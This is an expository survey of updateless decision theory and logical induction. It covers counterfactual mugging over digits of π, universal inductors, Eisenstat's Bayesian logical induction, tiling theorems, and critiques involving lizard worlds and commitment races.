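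Letting f grow doesn't fully solve the problem either. The guarantees apply because f(n) eventually passes every bad stage, but it also eventually passes the stage at which the market settles any given digit. If Omega uses the same digit in a much later problem, the agent will refuse to pay, against the wishes of its earlier self. Demski's setup avoids this conflict by assuming that the agent cares only about the current problem. An agent that cared about the whole series would need to fix one stage permanently, and the criterion guarantees nothing about a fixed stage.

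### Choosing f

The agent has to choose its policy after the prices have become sensible but before they reflect the fact it should be updateless about. Making f grow more slowly keeps the agent updateless about easier coins as well as harder ones, but it delays good decisions. Suppose the market first gives reasonable prices to claims about predictors at stage 100. With f(n) = √n, the agent benefits from problem 10,000 on, but with f(n) = log₂ n it has to wait until problem 2^100, about 10^30. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that pays Omega over easier digits must choose its policy using prices from a less informed stage, which give significant weight to stranger possibilities.

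There may also be no stage that works, just as a prior based only on short proofs may have no suitable length limit. This happens if the market computes the digit at stage 50 but doesn't link Omega's prediction to the agent's policy until stage 100. Logical inductors learn the link early only if it belongs to a pattern they have had time to learn.

A reader of *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* asked why the agent shouldn't add another level, using the market's prices at stage f(f(n)) to decide how to choose a policy from the prices at stage f(n). For problem 1,000,000 with f(n) = log₂ n, the agent would use the prices at stage 4 to decide how to use those at stage 20. Demski had already considered such a hierarchy in *Predictable Exploration*. He thought it might help in some games but would still leave open which stage should be the earliest with any power.

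Another reader, who had worked with several levels of delegation, made a similar point. Extra levels give more protection against learning the wrong fact too soon, but they also make the outcome depend more on foolish choices by the earliest level. This reader argued that no general method can find the right stage, because "too early" just means that the agent has updated on too little and "too late" that it has updated on too much. To know which information the agent should update on, a designer must already have thought about it or have been lucky with the prior.

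That argument leaves open whether anything useful can be proved about particular kinds of problems. Demski said he would be surprised to find a principled way of choosing f, but also surprised if nothing formal could be said about which choices are good. He called policy selection "just a dirty trick". It gives a precise definition of a mostly updateless agent, and he knew of no other trick that solved so many of the standard problems at once. But the agent fixes its policy early and can't keep thinking about which policy to use, and Demski had wanted a theory of logical updatelessness to explain how an agent could do that.

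## Universal inductors conditioned on axioms

In a logical inductor, a theorem prover's output changes the prices, so an updateless agent has to take its prior from a stage before the prover outputs a fact the agent should not update on. Soon after logical induction was published, Garrabrant suggested a version without a theorem prover, hoping it would be a better framework for thinking about updatelessness. The agent would learn theorems only by conditioning, so it could keep one distribution and let its policy depend on what it proved.

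A universal inductor is a sequence P₁, P₂, … of probability distributions over infinite bit strings. A program can calculate Pₙ(σ), the probability that the infinite string begins with σ, for any n and any finite string σ. If we treat "bit k is 1" as an atomic sentence, each Pₙ also gives a probability to every logical combination of such sentences. These probabilities must satisfy the logical induction criterion for a theorem prover that never outputs anything.

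To reason about PA, the designers interpret each bit as a sentence of arithmetic, and on day n they condition Pₙ on the theorems that a separate prover has listed by then. The resulting probabilities form a logical inductor over PA. Conditioning the same universal inductor on the axioms of set theory gives a logical inductor over set theory.

A universal inductor also has better conditional probabilities at finite stages, because every stage is a probability distribution. The early prices of an ordinary logical inductor need not obey the probability axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents on day 17 while ψ costs 1 cent, so the probability of φ given ψ would be 1,200%. They cap such ratios at 1, which is unnecessary with a universal inductor. Conditional probabilities matter to an updateless agent because it compares policies by conditioning on them.

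### How a whole theory gets positive probability

Conditioning on more and more of PA's axioms is safe only if the probability that they are all true stays above zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting distribution P∞ gives positive probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list.

To see why, let φₘ be the conjunction of the first m axioms, and suppose the limiting probability of φₘ falls to zero as m grows. A trader can buy a share when one of these conjunctions costs less than 50 cents, then another when one costs less than 25 cents, and so on, never spending more than $1. A world where all the axioms are true always remains plausible, and every share is worth $1 there, so the trader's plausible winnings have no upper bound, which the criterion forbids. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on logical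 induction, points out that beliefs that avoid premature certainty in this way are easy to condition on sentences that nobody has proved yet.

Algorithmic probability, the model for Demski's random-extension prior, lacks this property. Random programs have probability 0 of printing a complete extension of PA, so the probability that its standard form, the universal semimeasure, gives to the first m axioms tends to zero, and its conditional probabilities may misbehave. P∞ does at least as well on every string, up to a constant factor C:

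P∞(σ) > C × M(σ),

where M is the semimeasure. P∞ can do better on PA because no program can approximate it from below, as a program can with M.

Garrabrant left open whether the limits of any two universal inductors are within a constant factor of each other. If they are, the choice of inductor can add only a limited number of bits to the evidence an agent needs for any hypothesis.

### Garrabrant's updateless agent

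Garrabrant then tried to build an updateless agent from a universal inductor. The agent faces a numbered series of decision problems. In problem n, a computable utility function assigns each infinite string a value that depends only on the string's first f(n) bits, where f is also computable. In the simplest case, the utility is one of the bits.

The agent has two parts. One proves theorems and lists them, and the other chooses a policy for responding to the list. The second part evaluates each policy by the average utility, according to Pₙ, of the strings in which it outputs that policy. It chooses the policy with the highest average, and the agent applies this policy to the actual list.

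This looks updateless because the agent chooses its policy without using the list. Garrabrant nevertheless presented it as a failure. Of the many problems he saw, he concentrated on one that similar proposals share. A universal inductor is uncertain about which theory or model it is in, but Garrabrant's agent needs uncertainty about what computations output. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists the lack of "updatelessness for computations" as one of the two obstacles, and argues that it isn't specific to logical inductors. The other is that an agent cannot observe the results of actions it doesn't take, which also makes it hard to evaluate policies it doesn't choose.

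A short program prints the whole binary expansion of π. A string that matches π up to digit 10^100 and then departs from it needs a longer program, which must also specify the change. If that takes 30 extra bits, the longer program gets about a billionth of the first program's weight. A universal inductor that has run long enough can therefore predict late digits of a string that starts out like π, even if it has not been conditioned on the axioms of PA.

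### At most 200 bits of surprise

Suppose that π has a 150-bit program and that the constant C is 2^(−50). Then P∞ gives the entire infinite expansion a probability of at least 2^(−200). Let pₖ be the probability that P∞ gives to the true kth digit after seeing all the earlier ones. The product of the first n of these is the probability of the first n digits, which can't be lower than the probability of the whole expansion. Taking logarithms gives

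Σ log₂(1/pₖ) ≤ 200,

however many digits we include. Each term is the "surprise" of a digit in bits.

A true digit with a probability of 1/2 or less adds at least one bit of surprise, so there can be at most 200 such digits. A true digit with a probability of 10/11 or less adds at least log₂(11/10) ≈ 0.1375 bits, so there can be at most 200/0.1375, or about 1,450, of these.

If Omega runs a mugging on each digit in turn, the agent loses $10 only when the digit is 1 and the agent gave that outcome a probability of 10/11 or less. This can happen at most about 1,450 times, however many digits Omega uses. If Omega used the first million digits, about half of which are 1s, an agent that treated each digit as a fair coin would pay about 500,000 times.

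A more distant digit doesn't work as a coin flip either. As the agent sees more of the expansion, the total remaining surprise shrinks towards zero. Once it is below 0.1375 bits, the agent gives the whole remaining expansion a probability above 10/11, so it is at least that sure of every later digit.

For prediction, this is a strength. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) defends the method based on algorithmic probability as a formal account of inductive reasoning. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* shows that, on a sequence with no randomness, the method makes at most roughly as many errors as there are bits in the sequence's shortest description. This bound on the total doesn't show when the errors will occur, so the paper also bounds the number of future errors by the information in the sequence beyond what the predictor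 has already seen, plus some correction terms.

Garrabrant concluded that being updateless about the choice of theory was mostly a distraction, as was the early work on distributions over complete theories. Christiano replied that complete theories had been of interest as an analogy. Asking what a halting oracle (an imaginary device that reports whether any given program ever stops) will output might be a useful model for asking what a long computation will output. He still thought the analogy had been useful, but that it was time to move on.

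The analogy is reasonable for an agent that receives answers it can't check. It is weaker for the mugging, because the agent could work out the digit with enough computation but could never work out the oracle's answers that way.

### Facts learned through traders

No agent can run a universal inductor to its limit. When Diffractor applied the limit to the mugging, a reader raised the related objection that the inductor can't predict a digit too distant to compute efficiently. This is true at any finite stage, but the prediction changes as the agent runs the inductor longer.

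Benson-Tilsen uses the 10^100th binary digit of π as an example. The agent must first condition on enough axioms of PA, perhaps a thousand, to define π and the number 10^100. Otherwise the bit assigned to this digit has no connection with π. Given those axioms, the inductor at stage 10 can do no better than assign a probability of about 1/2 to the digit being 1. At a stage around 10^100, it assigns a probability of almost 0 or almost 1, depending on the true digit. The probability changes because some traders have had time to compute the digit and bet on it. The agent has conditioned on the same axioms both times, and no prover has announced anything about the digit.

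So if the digit is 1, an agent that keeps computing this prior more precisely will be willing to pay at first but will later refuse. Even without the theorem prover, mathematical facts still affect the prices.

It is also hard to remove such a fact. Suppose program X has output 0 by stage n. Benson-Tilsen points out that Pₙ provides no reasonable way to work out the probabilities it would have assigned if X had output 1. Conditioning on "X outputs 1" keeps only the strings in which that sentence is true, but leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The traders that produced those probabilities had already run X and may have used its output in bets on many other sentences.

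One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post thought this hidden learning was a problem even for an agent that only wants accurate beliefs. Some traders might be programs with their own goals that deliberately predict badly to influence whoever relies on the market. The commenter therefore would not trust a logical inductor's judgement at a finite stage, even after it had run for more than long enough to learn every logical fact we know.

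*UDT1.01* describes another design, which replaces each day's table of probabilities with an algorithm that computes an answer when someone asks a question. For a question about the nth bit, the algorithm might be allowed a number of steps proportional to n or n². This would help an early stage answer questions from its later self. But when n is large, known methods can find the nth binary digit of π in far fewer than n² steps, so with the larger allowance even an early algorithm could compute the digit and remove the agent's uncertainty about it.

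### Changing the digit inside an inductor

Diffractor worked out how an agent using the limiting distribution would do in the mugging. After seeing enough of π, the agent is nearly certain of the digit. If D is true, it refuses and saves $10. If D is false, it adopts the policy of paying, which costs almost nothing because it expects never to be asked. Omega predicts that it would have paid and gives it $100. Over many digits, half of them 1s, this averages $50 per mugging, compared with $45 for an agent that always pays.

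This success depends on what Omega changes when it imagines the other digit. If D is false and Omega changes only the message it sends, the agent still believes that D is false and would pay. But if D had really been true, the agent would have been nearly certain that it was true and would have refused to pay. If Omega also changed the agent's beliefs to match, it would predict this refusal and pay nothing, so the agent would earn $0 whatever the digit was.

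In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Omega gets around this by editing the agent's code. Diffractor argues that no clean edit exists for a universal inductor, because its traders include every efficient program and so compute π in countless ways. Some use well-known algorithms, and others use ones nobody has invented yet. Some work on encrypted data, estimate the digits by random sampling, or constantly check themselves and return an error if anyone tampers with them. A group of traders could even bet on an obscure sentence so that its price encoded digits of π for another trader to read.

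To make all these traders agree on a false digit, Omega would have to change other facts that their calculations depend on, then the facts connected with those, and eventually all of mathematics. Diffractor compares this to asking what an algorithm that uses a standard matrix factorisation would output if no such factorisation existed.

Omega could instead change only the most obvious calculations of π. Its prediction would then depend on how the traders compute π. Suppose D is false, and take two inductors that both give it a probability near 0. In the first, the most influential traders compute π in ways that Omega's edit misses, so the edited agent still disbelieves D and would pay. In the second, the edit changes those traders' calculations, so the edited agent believes D and would refuse. Omega gives $100 to the first agent and nothing to the second, although both have the same beliefs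 and policy in reality. Diffractor calls this an unfair problem because Omega rewards how an agent thinks rather than what it does.

Diffractor suggests that if the agent knows how Omega will edit its beliefs, it should modify itself to pay exactly when its probabilities show signs of the edit. The plan works only if Omega simulates the agent after the modification. Omega might instead reason that, if D were true, the agent would have found out before the game and modified itself to refuse.

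Diffractor concludes from these arguments and the case of the auxiliary bit that such problems have more to do with controlling the computation the predictor runs than with caring about mathematically impossible worlds.

### A mugging without a false digit

A reply to Diffractor, *Counterfactual mugging doesn't require spoofing*, describes a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega never has to imagine a false digit. At first, everyone has 10^5 steps of computation, too few to learn anything about a certain digit of π. Later, everyone has 10^100 steps, enough to compute it. At the earlier time, Omega sets r to its probability that the agent will later pay $1, given that the digit is odd. At the later time, if the digit is even, Omega gives the agent $10 with probability r. If it is odd, the agent chooses whether to pay Omega $1.

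Omega could be a logical inductor, or an ordinary agent with an incentive to choose r accurately. In either case, it doesn't yet know the digit, so it can consider an odd digit without editing anyone's code. Suppose the agent is sure to pay if asked, and Omega knows this. Then r is 1, and the agent's expected gain at the earlier time is

½ × $10 − ½ × $1 = $4.50.

An agent that follows its latest probabilities will refuse once it has computed that the digit is odd. If Omega expects this, r is 0 and the agent gets nothing when the digit is even. When Omega changed only the message, the agent could get the money by bluffing, but here it can't.

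This example answers the claim that such muggings always require a tampered version of the agent. It is compatible with the rest of Diffractor's conclusion, since paying is worthwhile only because it raises the r that Omega calculates. But the agent still needs a reason to pay after it has computed the digit, and the $4.50 comes from probabilities it held earlier. It could keep the stage of the universal inductor it had then, but that would bring back the problem of trusting an early stage.

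## Bayesian logical induction

A universal inductor's traders can compute a digit of π that no theorem prover has output, and their results change the prior itself. Sam Eisenstat, who also devised the untrollable prior, proposed a way to turn every change in an inductor's prices into an observation, whatever caused it, and called the result Bayesian logical induction. He did not publish it, but Demski and colleagues describe it in an appendix to *Understanding Trust*.

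### The problem of size

An agent observing a physical coin flip knows the possible observations in advance, and its policy assigns an action to each. An agent thinking about mathematics has no such list, so Demski and colleagues take its complete set of beliefs as the observation. A policy is then a function from belief states to actions, such as "pay if D costs less than 90 cents".

To compare such policies, the agent needs a probability now for each belief state it might have later. A logical inductor can't supply these, because on any given day it prices only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that lists all its prices is longer than any sentence it has priced. For example, if the language has two symbols and the inductor prices every string of up to 20 symbols, it prices about 2 million strings. At ten symbols per price, the full list takes about 21 million symbols, which is about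 a million times the length of the longest priced sentence. Waiting doesn't help, because by the time the inductor prices sentences of 21 million symbols, its list of prices is far longer than that.

A short description such as "whatever the algorithm outputs on day n" is no substitute, because it fits every possible outcome and so doesn't distinguish one belief state from another.

### Eisenstat's construction

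Eisenstat starts with a logical inductor whose prices are propositionally coherent every day, so it already behaves much like a probability distribution. He calls the sentences that the inductor actually prices on a given day "small" and all others "large". In the standard algorithm, the small sentences are those that some trader buys or sells that day. He can reprice the large sentences without making the market exploitable, provided that the number of small sentences grows faster than any polynomial.

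He also rounds the prices, so that only finitely many price lists are possible on each day. The rounding has to become finer quickly, or traders could profit from the errors.

Write Qₙ for the original inductor's price list on day n, q for one particular list written out in full, and q(φ) for the price of φ on that list. The new distribution Pₙ follows four rules:

1. Small sentences keep their rounded prices from Qₙ.
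2. For any later day m, Pₙ(φ | Qₘ = q) = q(φ).
3. If the condition gives the lists for several later days, the latest list determines the probability.
4. Pₙ(φ) = Σ Pₙ(Qₙ₊₁ = q) q(φ), with the sum over all possible lists for day n + 1.

The second rule makes the agent trust its later self. When Demski gave up on his GLS prior, he had already suggested that such trust might be nearly all the structure a prior needs. The fourth rule requires today's price for a sentence to be the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by their probabilities.

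If the inductor's list on day n + 1 is q, the new probability of φ is q(φ). By the second rule, Pₙ also gives φ this probability conditional on that list. Each stage is therefore the previous stage conditioned on one large sentence stating that list, even though the traders who produced the new prices did nothing resembling conditioning. The theorem prover must eventually announce that sentence too, because the agent is now certain of it.

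### Two stages with numbers

Suppose D, the sentence about the distant digit of π, costs 50 cents today, and only two price lists are possible tomorrow. D costs 95 cents on the high list and 20 cents on the low one. If w is today's probability of the high list, the fourth rule requires

0.95w + 0.20(1 − w) = 0.50,

so w = 0.4. The second rule then determines the probability of every combination.

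| Tomorrow's list | Probability today | With D true | With D false |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Low | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Total | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the high list appears, conditioning gives D a probability of 0.38/0.40 = 0.95, which matches its price of 95 cents on that list. The rules also give today's probability for a sentence whose price appears only on tomorrow's lists. If such a sentence costs 90 cents on the high list and 40 cents on the low one, its probability today is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6.

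Suppose Omega runs the mugging tomorrow and today's prior correctly links Omega's predictions to the agent's policy. The agent can choose among four policies, since it may pay or refuse after each list. If Omega keeps the actual list fixed when it imagines the other value of the digit, paying is worth −$4.50 after the high list and $78 after the low one. The best policy is to pay only after the low list, which earns $46.80 on average, compared with $45 for always paying.

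If Omega instead averages over both lists using today's probabilities, as in the second version of the mugging with evidence, the agent should pay after the high list as well. Paying then adds 0.4 × $50 = $20 to its expected winnings and costs an expected 0.38 × $10 = $3.80. With the same fixed prior, the agent should therefore refuse at 95 cents in one case and pay in the other. An agent that uses the coin-flip prior, one of the coherent priors over PA, or simply the newest prices can't do both.

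### What the rules leave open

The rules do not determine how likely each future list is. The example could include a third possible list, with probability t, on which D still costs 50 cents. The fourth rule would then hold for every t from 0 to 1 if the high and low lists shared the remaining probability in the ratio 4 to 6.

The choice affects how much the agent values further thought. Suppose Omega keeps the list fixed, and the agent can pay $1 to see tomorrow's prices before it answers. Seeing them raises its expected winnings by 1.80(1 − t) dollars, so it should pay only if t is below 4/9.

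Demski and colleagues point out that the rules even allow t = 1, meaning the agent is certain its prices won't change. Any actual change then has probability zero. The second rule still gives a conditional probability for each new list, but the prior no longer helps the agent choose what to do when a new list appears. All policies that pay at 50 cents get the same score, whatever they do at 20 or 95 cents.

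This solution also clashes with what the inductor has learned. "Some price will be different tomorrow" can be a small sentence, and since prices keep changing, the market comes to price it near $1. But the large beliefs can give probability 1 to a list on which no price has changed. In ordinary logical induction this conflict wouldn't matter, because nobody expects large sentences to have sensible prices. Here, however, an agent would use the large beliefs to judge its policies, and Demski and colleagues accept that the construction is incomplete until further conditions connect the large beliefs to the small ones.

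They also sketch a version without rounding, which replaces the sum in the fourth rule with an integral over all price lists q. It uses the probability that tomorrow's list falls within a distance ε of q and lets ε shrink to zero. The formula needs a correction because the regions around q shrink along with ε, so the right-hand side tends to 0 even when φ is a tautology, whose probability is 1. The natural fix is to divide by the volume of each region.

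### Soto and Demski's updateless theory

An agent with well-chosen probabilities for its future belief states still has to judge what would follow from adopting a policy. Martín Soto worked on this problem with Demski during a research fellowship in the summer of 2023. Soto's CV lists the result, "Logically Updateless Decision-Making", as a technical report with Demski and Alex Appel. The report added rationality conditions to logical induction that were enough to specify a version of updateless decision theory.

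The report's goals for such a theory included a tiling result, which is a proof that an agent following the theory would not want to change it. In the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto explained the idea as the agent not needing commitments, meaning that it should act exactly as it would if it could bind itself in advance. Demski and colleagues later wrote that the work had produced no tiling theorem and that the version of updateless theory it reached was "not a very good one", but they did not describe its particular faults.

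Soto's own doubts were more general. He wrote that letting a future action depend on future information helps in some situations and invites exploitation in others, and that no single rule can distinguish the two for every prior. The agent has to decide using its prior before it can find out whether that prior is accurate on the question. Extra coherence conditions can rule out some bad priors, but the agent would still have to rely on its prior.

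### Two further conditions

Demski and colleagues prefer an agent that chooses one response at a time, as in Wei Dai's first version of the theory. Such an agent doesn't have to write out an entry for every possible belief state, but it still has to condition on sentences such as "when my price list is q, I pay", which are also large because they contain q.

Eisenstat's rules specify what to believe given a later price list, but they barely constrain what to believe given a response to such a list. Demski and colleagues conjecture that two more conditions would help.

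The first is real-value coherence, which requires expectations of numerical quantities to be consistent, so that E[A + B] = E[A] + E[B]. Suppose that, given "when my price list is q, I pay", the agent expects an average prize of $50 and an average payment of $5. Its expected utility should be $45. But because the condition is a large sentence, an agent without real-value coherence could expect a net amount of −$5 and refuse to pay.

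Soto proposed the other condition, universal instantiation. The agent should believe a claim about any particular c at least as strongly as it believes the claim about all x, even if naming c makes the sentence large. For example, the law "for every price list x, Omega predicts payment on x exactly when the agent's program pays on x" is short, and the market can learn to price it at, say, 98 cents. Its instance for a particular list q might be millions of symbols long. Universal instantiation requires that instance to have a probability of at least 0.98, so the agent can apply what it has learned about predictors in general to the case it must decide.

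How well this works depends on how unsure the agent is about its own response. If it considers paying and refusing at q equally likely, the instance can fail with probability at most 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 given either response. Omega then predicts payment with probability at least 0.96 if the agent pays and at most 0.04 if it refuses, which is more than enough to make paying worthwhile at even odds. But if the agent assigns only 1% probability to paying at q, the 2% of cases in which the law may fail could include every case in which it pays. Universal instantiation would then guarantee nothing about the consequences of paying.

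### The tiling theorems

*Understanding Trust* contains four tiling theorems, all for an agent with an ordinary probability distribution and a given set of observations. The simplest covers an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. The others cover an agent that chooses one response at a time. This is more realistic because the agent has to trust choices it hasn't yet worked out.

One of these theorems assumes that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each of that policy's responses also looks at least as good when considered separately. This excludes cases like the two-button problem, where an agent can get stuck on red. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this theorem because the agent's trust in itself follows directly from the assumption that it never falls into such traps.

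Their main theorem makes the agent reason about how it will choose. Suppose it could install a fixed response to some other observation. It can only change one response in this way, and the response it installs can't itself be a self-modification. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Installing the response is worth the same as merely pretending to install it in a case where the agent's other self would have given that response anyway.
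2. That is worth no more than the best available pair, consisting of an ordinary action now and a response by the other self.
3. The agent expects that if its other self picks its half of the best pair, the outcome will be at least as good as the value of that pair.
4. The agent is certain that its other self, choosing alone, will pick that half.
5. The agent is certain that its other self chooses by maximising expected utility.

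It follows that some ordinary action now is at least as good as modifying the other self. The agent doesn't need to know which response its other self will choose. The fourth theorem, in an appendix, has the same conclusion but a different set of assumptions, one of which is that learning one response never changes which other response is best.

The third step is demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Suppose the best pair is worth $45, but the agent expects only $40 from "whatever response my other self works out". Installing the $45 response looks $5 better than leaving the choice open, so the agent modifies itself. An agent with limited computing power will often be in this position. The argument also uses the agent's expectations about its own expectations, and applying a probability distribution to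 itself in this way requires special care.

Demski and colleagues describe all four theorems as "mathematical sketches". They have no theorem for agents that are uncertain about computations, but they conjecture that adding some version of real-value coherence and universal instantiation to Bayesian logical induction would let the one-response-at-a-time theory and its tiling results carry over to such agents.

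### An attempt to prove the conjecture

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned paper written no earlier than September 2025, claims a result of this kind for an agent built on a Bayesian logical inductor. It first weakens the third step. If the agent undervalues its other self's choice by at most ε, then no self-modification can look more than ε better than the best ordinary action. The error does not grow in the remaining steps, so in the example above self-modification can look at most $5 better.

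The paper then argues that this error shrinks as the agent learns. The agent faces the same kind of decision repeatedly and compares its estimates with the rewards it gets. If the estimates track the rewards, and its probabilities for the relevant comparisons match how often those comparisons hold, the average advantage it sees in modifying itself tends to zero. The proof uses both conjectured conditions. Real-value coherence relates the agent's probability that one option beats another to its estimates of the two options. Universal instantiation applies those estimates to a particular action when the agent conditions on taking it.

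The proof also relies on two assumptions about the problem, that one response is not evidence about another and that one action is best whatever the other response is. Both assumptions fail in the two-button problem if the agent's two selves run the same program, since pressing green is then evidence that the other self presses green, and green is best only if the other self presses it too.

The paper offers two ways to relax these requirements. The agent could limit itself to situations where the action it takes is best against every response, though it might then miss the best overall outcome. Or it could commit to trying every pair of responses infinitely often, at a rate that falls towards zero. The paper claims that, with enough exploration, tiling follows without any assumption about how the pairs' values are arranged.

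Even if the proofs are correct, an average that tends to zero is a weak guarantee against self-modification. An agent could prefer to modify itself in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which is only 20 of the first million rounds. The average would still tend to zero, but one permanent change could end the agent's commitment to its old policy. The theorem covers only modifications to a single response, so each one does less damage, but this leaves out the modifications that would matter most.

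The result that relies on exploration also assumes that the rewards from each pair of responses look random, with a fixed average, to every program within the agent's computing limits. A series of muggings over digits of π meets this assumption only while the digits are too hard for the agent to compute. Once it can compute them, a program can pick out the rounds in which D is true, and in those rounds paying always loses $10. The agent also values its policies by the current round's estimates, so the paper doesn't show that it would follow its earlier judgement after computing the digit.

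Demski has meanwhile taken up a problem that doesn't require a commitment prior. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring programme MATS, he is modelling trust between agents that do update. He represents human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and aims to work out when the first should trust the second.

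## Whether any early prior deserves this authority

Even if one of these constructions met every technical requirement, an agent would need a reason to act on its probabilities. The usual reason is stability. If the agent later acts on different probabilities, its earlier self has an incentive to constrain its later choices. That argument assumes the earlier self's probabilities are worth protecting, and critics of updateless choice have mostly attacked this assumption.

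### Wrong about mathematics for ever

An ordinary Bayesian can start with a fairly poor prior because evidence gradually outweighs it. Wyeth (2025) argues in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* that an updateless agent gives up this protection. If its prior also covers mathematics, the agent may follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about a mathematical question. Wyeth writes that he "just would not build a robot that way."

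The objection needs qualifying because an updateless agent can still use later proofs by making its policy depend on them. But an early mistake does lasting harm if the prior is wrong about what a proof is evidence for, or if the agent's behaviour after learning the truth affects its payoff in worlds to which the prior gives too much probability.

Suppose Omega runs 1,000 muggings on sentences of the form "N is composite", each about a different number of roughly 100 digits. The early prior contains no information about how rare primes are, so it assigns each sentence probability 1/2. Omega uses that prior to average over everything the agent might have learned. The agent later discovers that only about one such number in 230 is prime, but it keeps paying because each mugging is worth $45 in expectation under the early prior. About 996 of the numbers are composite, so the agent pays about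 $9,960 and receives about $400.

Wyeth also asks how early the prior should be. He talked to updateless decision theorists for a week and found no agreement. The strictest answer is that it should date from before the agent existed, in case others reasoned about its code when deciding whether to build it. The agent would then have to choose commitments knowing only what it could work out about the universe by pure reason.

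Wyeth prefers an agent that forms commitments from everything it knows now, judging policies by evidential decision theory (EDT). Online discussions call the result "Son of EDT", meaning whatever an EDT agent would turn itself into. If such an agent learned how rare primes are before it made any commitments, it would refuse to pay in muggings over composite numbers. It could still commit to paying in muggings over digits of π it had not yet computed. It would lose only in muggings it failed to anticipate, and he thinks success in the anticipated ones is all we can reasonably ask.

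Wyeth grants that this agent has much of the same problem. If it can modify itself freely, it may do so at the moment of its creation, when it knows almost nothing, and commit itself to the same poor judgement. It might do somewhat better on mathematics, because each modification can use every fact proved so far, and because it may need to do a lot of mathematics before it concludes that it should modify itself. Wyeth would also welcome a prior under which nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is competent, but he doesn't know how to construct one.

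A reader of Wyeth's post suggested treating the ignorant early agent and the informed later one as separate agents, with the later one deciding when to defer. This gives the authority to the later agent, which would then need its own reason to pay Omega once it knew that D was true.

### Lizard worlds

An agent that starts out ignorant needs a broad prior, or it can't learn which world it is in. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues that a broad prior can stop an updateless agent from learning. His example is a world run by lizards who reward the agent if its policy is to act like an updating agent everywhere else, including on Earth.

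Let λ be the prior probability of Lizard World and R the lizards' reward. A policy of paying Omega on Earth is worth 45(1 − λ), and a policy of refusing is worth λR, so the agent refuses if

λR > 45(1 − λ).

At λ = 1/2, any reward above $45 is enough, but at λ = 1/1000 the reward has to exceed $44,955. Even if the agent lives on Earth for a thousand years without seeing a lizard, these thresholds stay the same, because the inequality contains only prior probabilities.

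Wei Dai replied that updating agents have a similar problem. Someone who starts out fairly confident that a god rewards people after death for never eating apples will avoid apples for life. Dai thinks working out what our priors should be is part of philosophy, and he expects reasonable priors to give such hypotheses little weight.

Demski answered that there are more ways to correct an updating agent. Evidence can count against a strange hypothesis, and people can correct the agent's estimates of what its actions are worth. Dai's god leaves no evidence, but people could still teach an updating agent that avoiding apples is worth little. Neither remedy lowers the prior probability of Lizard World, and only that prior probability matters to an updateless agent. The hypothesis therefore still determines what the agent does on Earth, even though it contradicts everything the agent sees there.

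Another reader pointed out that lizards with opposite tastes might cancel out. Suppose lizards who reward refusal have probability 0.001, lizards who reward payment have probability 0.0008, and both offer $100,000. Refusing then earns an expected $100 from the lizards, and paying earns $80. The $20 difference is less than the roughly $45 that paying is worth on Earth, so the agent pays. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem, but he doubted that everything would cancel. He still expected that other possible worlds would often influence an agent with a broad prior more than its knowledge of its own world did.

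Dai's answer is right in principle, since a prior with small enough λR causes no trouble. But the designers have a harder task than in ordinary Bayesian reasoning, because they have to get the weights of strange worlds roughly right before the agent has seen anything, and no later evidence can correct them.

### A condition on learning

Demski proposed a test for whether an updateless agent learns. Let Pₙ be the distribution the agent would have after updating its prior on its first n observations. The agent passes if, for every n, there is a time after which all its decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ.

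This includes n = 0, so the agent must eventually satisfy its original prior and every updated version of it at once. That is impossible with λ = 1/2 and R = $100, because under P₀, refusing Omega is always better, while under a later distribution that has ruled out Lizard World, paying is better when the coin is new. The test therefore excludes priors that let other possible worlds outweigh the agent's own forever.

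A mugging can violate the condition even without lizards. Suppose Omega returns every week and always uses the same digit of π. Under the prior, paying has an expected value of $45 each week, so an updateless agent never stops paying. After a hundred weeks it has paid $1,000 to benefit a world in which the digit is different. Dai was content with this result.

Demski's weaker condition, "eventual learning", would make the agent stop. At time t the agent uses P_f(t), where f grows without bound, so it eventually updates on any given fact. Choosing f is the same problem that arises in policy selection with a logical inductor. Demski uses eventual learning to show that an updateless agent may fail to learn what decision problem it faces, although the standard claim that such an agent "solves" the mugging assumes that it knows this. He doesn't claim that rationality requires eventual learning.

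An imaginary critic in Demski's post objects that an updateless agent departs from the best play in its own branch only when it has a good reason to, and that a prior that excludes such reasons would be delusional unless reality excludes them too. Demski concedes that reality doesn't exclude lizards or endless muggings over one digit. He answers that a reason supplied by the prior may not be a good one, because we usually just stipulate that the prior describes the problem correctly. He also suspects that an agent with limited computing power can believe in only finitely many links between branches at a time, which might limit the links' influence without a special rule.

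### Agents whose priors disagree

Even a sensible prior can lead to bad outcomes when other agents have different priors. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto illustrates this with Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other. Suppose each driver's payoff is −10 for a crash, −1 for giving way, and 0 for holding course while the other gives way. If a driver assigns probability q to the other giving way to a committed opponent, then committing to hold course has an expected payoff of −10(1 − q). This is better than giving way when q is above 0.9. Two updateless drivers who start with q = 0.95 will both commit, each expecting a payoff of −0.5, and they will crash.

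Thinking longer about the other driver might reveal the danger. But a driver who learns that the other has committed will want to give way, and the other can exploit this. The best policy under the prior may therefore be to commit before thinking any further, which is how a "commitment race" starts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can respond to whatever it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed but pointed out that agents with different priors will let their actions depend on different information and may therefore fail to coordinate. He saw no convincing argument that superintelligent agents would start with priors compatible enough to prevent this.

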